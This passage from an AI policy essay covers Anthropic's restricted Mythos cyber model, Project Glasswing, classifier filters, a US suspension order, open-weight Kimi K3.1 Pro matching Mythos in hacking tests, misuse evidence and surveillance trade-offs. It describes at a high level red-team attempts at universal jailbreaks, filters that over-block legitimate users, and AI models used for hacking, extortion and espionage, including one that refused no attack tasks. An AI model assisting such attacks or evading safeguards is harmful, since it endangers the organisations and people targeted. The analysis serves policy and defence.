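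The opposite complaint is that companies have too much freedom to police themselves. Under the accord, they hire the auditors, and Anthropic alone decided when its January run would be safe enough to start. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, rather than any single company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the calls for guardrails after Anthropic announced its delay.

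Amodei defends voluntary action as a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company force others to match them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks a larger effect is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Both effects are probably real, but no one has measured which is stronger.

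Lifland supports giving officials the power to block training and releases, but he expects their decisions to be disputed because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well enough to settle disagreements. He still prefers this to trusting companies to judge their own risks.

Antitrust law limits what companies can do together without the government, because competitors who agree to delay their products or restrict output may be forming an illegal cartel, whatever their motive. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities: voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with one another, by decision of a shared auditor, or because a law requires it. The proposal names antitrust as a particular obstacle. The legal risk is greatest when rivals make the agreement themselves and smallest when a law compels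 each of them to stop.

This may partly explain why Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its run. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself or publishing safety standards for others to adopt. But a company that acts alone risks losing customers to rivals that carry on, and an agreement is meant to remove that risk.

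The government could let AI companies agree to slow development under existing law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also lets competitors make agreements under official supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the act to help the country produce more of what it needed, and a company that did not want to slow down could argue in court that it does not cover an agreement to produce less.

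## Can misuse of cheap AI be contained, and at what price?

Slowing the development of frontier models does nothing about the models people already have. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a rule can target either the frontier, which keeps moving, or a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Few companies work at the frontier, but a fixed ability soon becomes cheap, so a rule against its misuse has to cover more people every year.

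### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to sell it to the public. It had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complicated software. A developer therefore cannot easily remove the dangerous skill without weakening the useful one.

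Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, an approach that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls differential access. The launch partners in Project Glasswing, as the programme is called, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and health care, across more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

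The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. It expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in them. It had reported 530 and knew of 75 fixes. Openwall (2026) quotes the company's public count for flaws of every severity, which was 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

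If all 75 fixes for serious flaws came in the six weeks after the launch, fixing 3,900 at that rate would take about six years. The rate should have risen later, because many of the reports were recent and software makers usually get 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes it. But a model that is better at finding flaws does not help much while there are too few people to check the reports, write the fixes and persuade users to install them.

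The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but this meant outsiders could not check most of its figures.

Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supports him. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) on a combined score from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

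The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws mattered, both of which save time for the people who write the fixes.

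### Filters and customer checks

The restricted period lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and kept Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for vetted users (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release.

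Fable's safeguards depend on every request passing through Anthropic's servers. Programs called classifiers flag requests that concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation or the building of advanced AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the system can then refuse the request or pass it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user it has done so.

A few lines of text are often all a classifier has to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones, and a defender testing a network may type the same words as an attacker. Many users complained that Fable's filters blocked too much, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). One solution is to verify who the customer is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some filters for security professionals who have shown that their work is legitimate.

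Outside testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will. It therefore also watches for suspicious patterns of use and keeps customers' data for 30 days so its staff can investigate. This means customers lose some privacy, which matters a good deal to a law firm or a hospital.

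Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone. It believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), the government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

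Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge whether cutting off hundreds of millions of people was reasonable. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. The letter stopped use of a hosted model worldwide within hours, which shows how effective control of such models can be.

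On 30 November Anthropic went beyond filters and paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep pace with development.

### When anyone can download the model

Amodei argues that the danger of misuse depends heavily on how well developers protect and test their models. This is true of models that stay on their developers' servers, but an attacker can choose any available model, so one capable model with published weights can undo much of what other developers' precautions achieve.

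Such a model arrived in November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three of them, the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the hardest simulation. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

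Defenders therefore had about seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and the first open one appeared about five months later. The test suggests that restricting Mythos delayed general access to its skills by months rather than years. It does not prove that $42 is enough to break into a bank, because a simulation cannot reproduce everything a real company's staff would do during an attack.

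The table shows which controls still work after publication.

| Point of control | Model on the developer's servers | Model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Stop most harmful requests | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring and customer checks | Developer can close accounts | Developer sees nothing |
| Staged release | Gives defenders a head start | Over |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Can check who rents | Can still check, but only if the user needs to rent |
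| Criminal law | Applies, with the developer's records as evidence | Applies, with less evidence |
| Patches, DNA screening and vaccines | Work | Work equally well |

Developers can build some protection into a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of later training meant to add it, and the removal had little effect on its performance in other subjects. This method seems promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. It would probably work less well for hacking, because Mythos's hacking skill came from its general skill with software. The method also depends on developers being willing to use it.

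Cloud companies can still help contain misuse because most people who want to run the largest open-weight models have to rent a server. These companies can verify customers' identities, keep payment records and respond to court orders. But they do not normally look at what customers are running, and many businesses would not rent from one that did. Smaller models also match the largest models' current scores on many tests within a year or so, and people can run them without renting a server. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that once a capable model runs on local hardware, outsiders can no longer detect its misuse, enforce its safeguards or check what it is for.

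Criminal law applies to an act regardless of the tool used. Hacking a hospital is a crime with or without an AI model, and police can investigate the stolen money and the victims' computers. Legislators could also ban the sharing of dangerous models, but they have been reluctant to ban the sharing of information. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that became law applies only to people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. Even where the law applies, prison deters only people who expect to be caught and care about it, and the few who want to cause a massacre may do neither.

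Barriers outside AI work even when no one knows who has a model. Patching a software flaw protects against every attacker, as does requiring a second proof of identity as well as a password. A DNA supplier that checks its orders can refuse a dangerous one whether the customer designed it with Kimi or a textbook. But these barriers are expensive because people have to put them up in millions of places.

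### How much misuse has there been?

The best experiment on biological misuse found that AI gave little help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

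AI may still have made a difference, because only nine people finished and the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a 26 per cent fall to a 2.6-fold rise.

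The participants used the models of summer 2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. The trial also does not show what AI could do for people who already have some training, or for a group with a year to practise. Experiments like this take months to run and more months to analyse, so developers will usually have replaced the models tested by the time the results appear. Still, they are much better evidence than written tests. Toner cites a document from early 2025 in which OpenAI judged its models to be on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The trial that summer suggests that the models' good scores on written tests did not translate into laboratory skill for the people using them.

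People already use AI for criminal hacking and espionage. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though the model sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it mostly saw people using AI to speed up old methods. All these reports are older than Mythos. They cover only misuse that a developer noticed on its own servers, and nobody can monitor models that run on private computers in the same way.

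In October 2026, so many critical flaws were disclosed in widely used software that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) says that AI's cyber risks began to materialise then, and that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert is a prominent supporter of open models, so his doubts about them carry some weight. But he also sees the strain as a sign that people are repairing the internet, and the number of disclosed flaws does not show how many attackers had used.

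A big theft that looks like AI misuse may be mostly ordinary hacking. Hackers who stole billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance hijacked one of the company's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued that nothing else in the operation needed AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026).

### Delay or resilience?

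If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, delaying it helps only if people use the time to prepare. Toner calls the gap between the frontier and widely available models an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, build the best models into defensive software and plan how to recover from a large attack. They could also prepare for pandemics by stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work on many strains. Toner offers these ideas as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

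A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by recognising the danger earlier. Toner favours modest delays, such as the months that companies already keep new models private. She opposes trying to block the spread of an ability indefinitely, and she reads the plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an attempt to do this. Besides the threat of sabotage between great powers, their plan includes tracking chips, locking down model weights and strengthening safeguards to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

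Seven months is enough time for some defenders to fix their systems, but not for others. A company that learned of a flaw in April and fixed it in June gave its customers five months to install the update before Kimi's weights came out. But WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and many hospitals still run equipment that the maker no longer updates.

Kapoor and Narayanan put less faith in delay and prefer resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a technical advance suddenly made capable models cheap to train, a country that had relied on withholding them would have no other defence. Their earlier essay for the same institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, had already proposed resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risks. *Societal Adaptation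 to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related case for improving society's ability to cope with AI as well as changing what AI can do.

Their best evidence comes from software security. For years, free programs have searched code for flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could download these programs too, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better and could test them before release. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

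They also explain why governments have not already built all this resilience. It needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at. An order to a few AI companies is quicker and more satisfying. This explanation is fair, but it weakens their case, because a policy that depends on competent government may fail again for the same reasons.

The two positions are close in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and Toner wants most of the effort to go into preparation. They disagree more sharply with people who think that some attacks will move too fast for any defence. A software company can send out a patch overnight, and victims can often restore their files from a backup. Biological attacks are harder to stop and recover from. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19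 virus in January 2020, and the first properly tested vaccines reached the public that December, after the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people. A better-prepared world could produce vaccines faster, but perhaps not fast enough for a virus designed to spread.

A common reply is that defenders will always have newer models than terrorists. Toner thinks newer models will help in some cases, but a small hospital with no security staff gets little protection from a model it never uses. She also concedes that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive at once. She does not apply it to AI systems that escape human control.

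### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a society should do if it discovers a weapon that is cheap and impossible to defend against. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to wisdom, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it is discovered.

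His main example is called "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is very hard to make, but physicists in the 1930s could not have been sure of this. Suppose they had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The ingredients would be in every town, and the instructions would fit on a sheet of paper. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

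Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point produce abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless society leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing something illegal, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will always want to cause destruction.

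A society facing easy nukes would therefore have to give up at least one of these features. It can hardly make everyone harmless, so Bostrom considers extremely effective policing. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an official when someone seems to be building a weapon. He does not recommend this for the present world, and he recognises that such a system could serve a tyrant. But he claims that if a black ball existed, constant surveillance might be the only alternative to losing one city after another.

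No one has shown that AI is such a technology. A model gives advice or writes code, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to get materials and do the laboratory work, where most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed. Hackers can do enormous damage, but they have not destroyed a city. The argument would apply most directly if AI made some biological weapon easy to produce from ordinary supplies. People who worry about this want to act before anyone finds out whether it can, which means accepting the drawbacks of surveillance to prevent something that is only a possibility.

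### What it would take to police small users

Enforcing a limit requires more intrusion when more people own the hardware. The table shows how this applies to one dangerous ability as the equipment needed to run it shrinks.

| Hardware needed | Who has it | What enforcement would involve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | The owners of about 1,000 large data centres | Inspecting companies |
| 100 chips | Tens of thousands of data centres | Searching electricity records and visiting ordinary businesses |
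| One eight-chip server | Universities, hospitals, small companies and anyone who rents | Checking every customer and recording what they run |
| One gaming graphics card | Tens of millions of households | Controlling the software on private computers |

In the first row, inspectors visit companies that expect them and have lawyers. By the last row, the authority has to know what individuals do at home, because a gaming computer running a dangerous model looks just like one running a game. Toner points out that if a bomb needed less and less uranium, inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little uranium.

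Even a very accurate monitoring system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 50 million people own a computer that can run the model, and 500 of them are planning an attack. The software catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It therefore flags 495 planners and about 50,000 others, so roughly 99 in 100 suspects have done nothing wrong. Police would have to search every suspect's home or ignore most of the alerts. The system would also miss five planners, who in the easy-nukes world could destroy up to five cities.

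Whoever runs such a system also gains great power. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers to watch 16 million people, and they still could not read everything they collected, a limit that AI removes. In June Amodei warned in Anthropic's policy essay that AI could infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from widely available information, something current civil liberties law was not designed for. If a government could find every would-be terrorist this way, it could also find every journalist's source.

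Governments can also abuse their powers over AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the American government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began after the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal court in California ruled in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants restrictions to specify how far they would go, and whether that includes banning open-weight models, requiring approval for every release or stopping researchers from moving abroad.

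They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be. The June order against Anthropic did all three. A law that makes DNA suppliers check their customers also burdens innocent people, but the burden is small and the law goes through a legislature.

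The public would lose useful tools as well. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. In the 1990s, the American government tried to keep strong encryption from criminals by restricting the technology that now protects online banking. A ban on capable open models might similarly take tools away from small security teams while criminals kept the copies they had already downloaded.

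Supporters of a halt reply that their proposal would hardly affect ordinary people. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most people do not keep dozens of top AI chips in their garages and would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. This is largely right at first for a ban on new frontier training, and Toner agrees that chip controls are much more realistic when they aim at the frontier. But such a ban leaves existing models in use, so it does nothing to contain their misuse. It would also become more intrusive if better methods let developers train dangerous models on a few chips.

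Domestic surveillance would not solve the problem, because a country can only search its own territory and Kimi's weights are on computers all over the world. A government that monitored every household could still be attacked from abroad. The remaining protection against hacking is to defend the systems that attackers target. To prevent biological attacks, governments can still police the physical supplies an attacker needs. Monitoring DNA companies and the makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring everyone who owns a computer.
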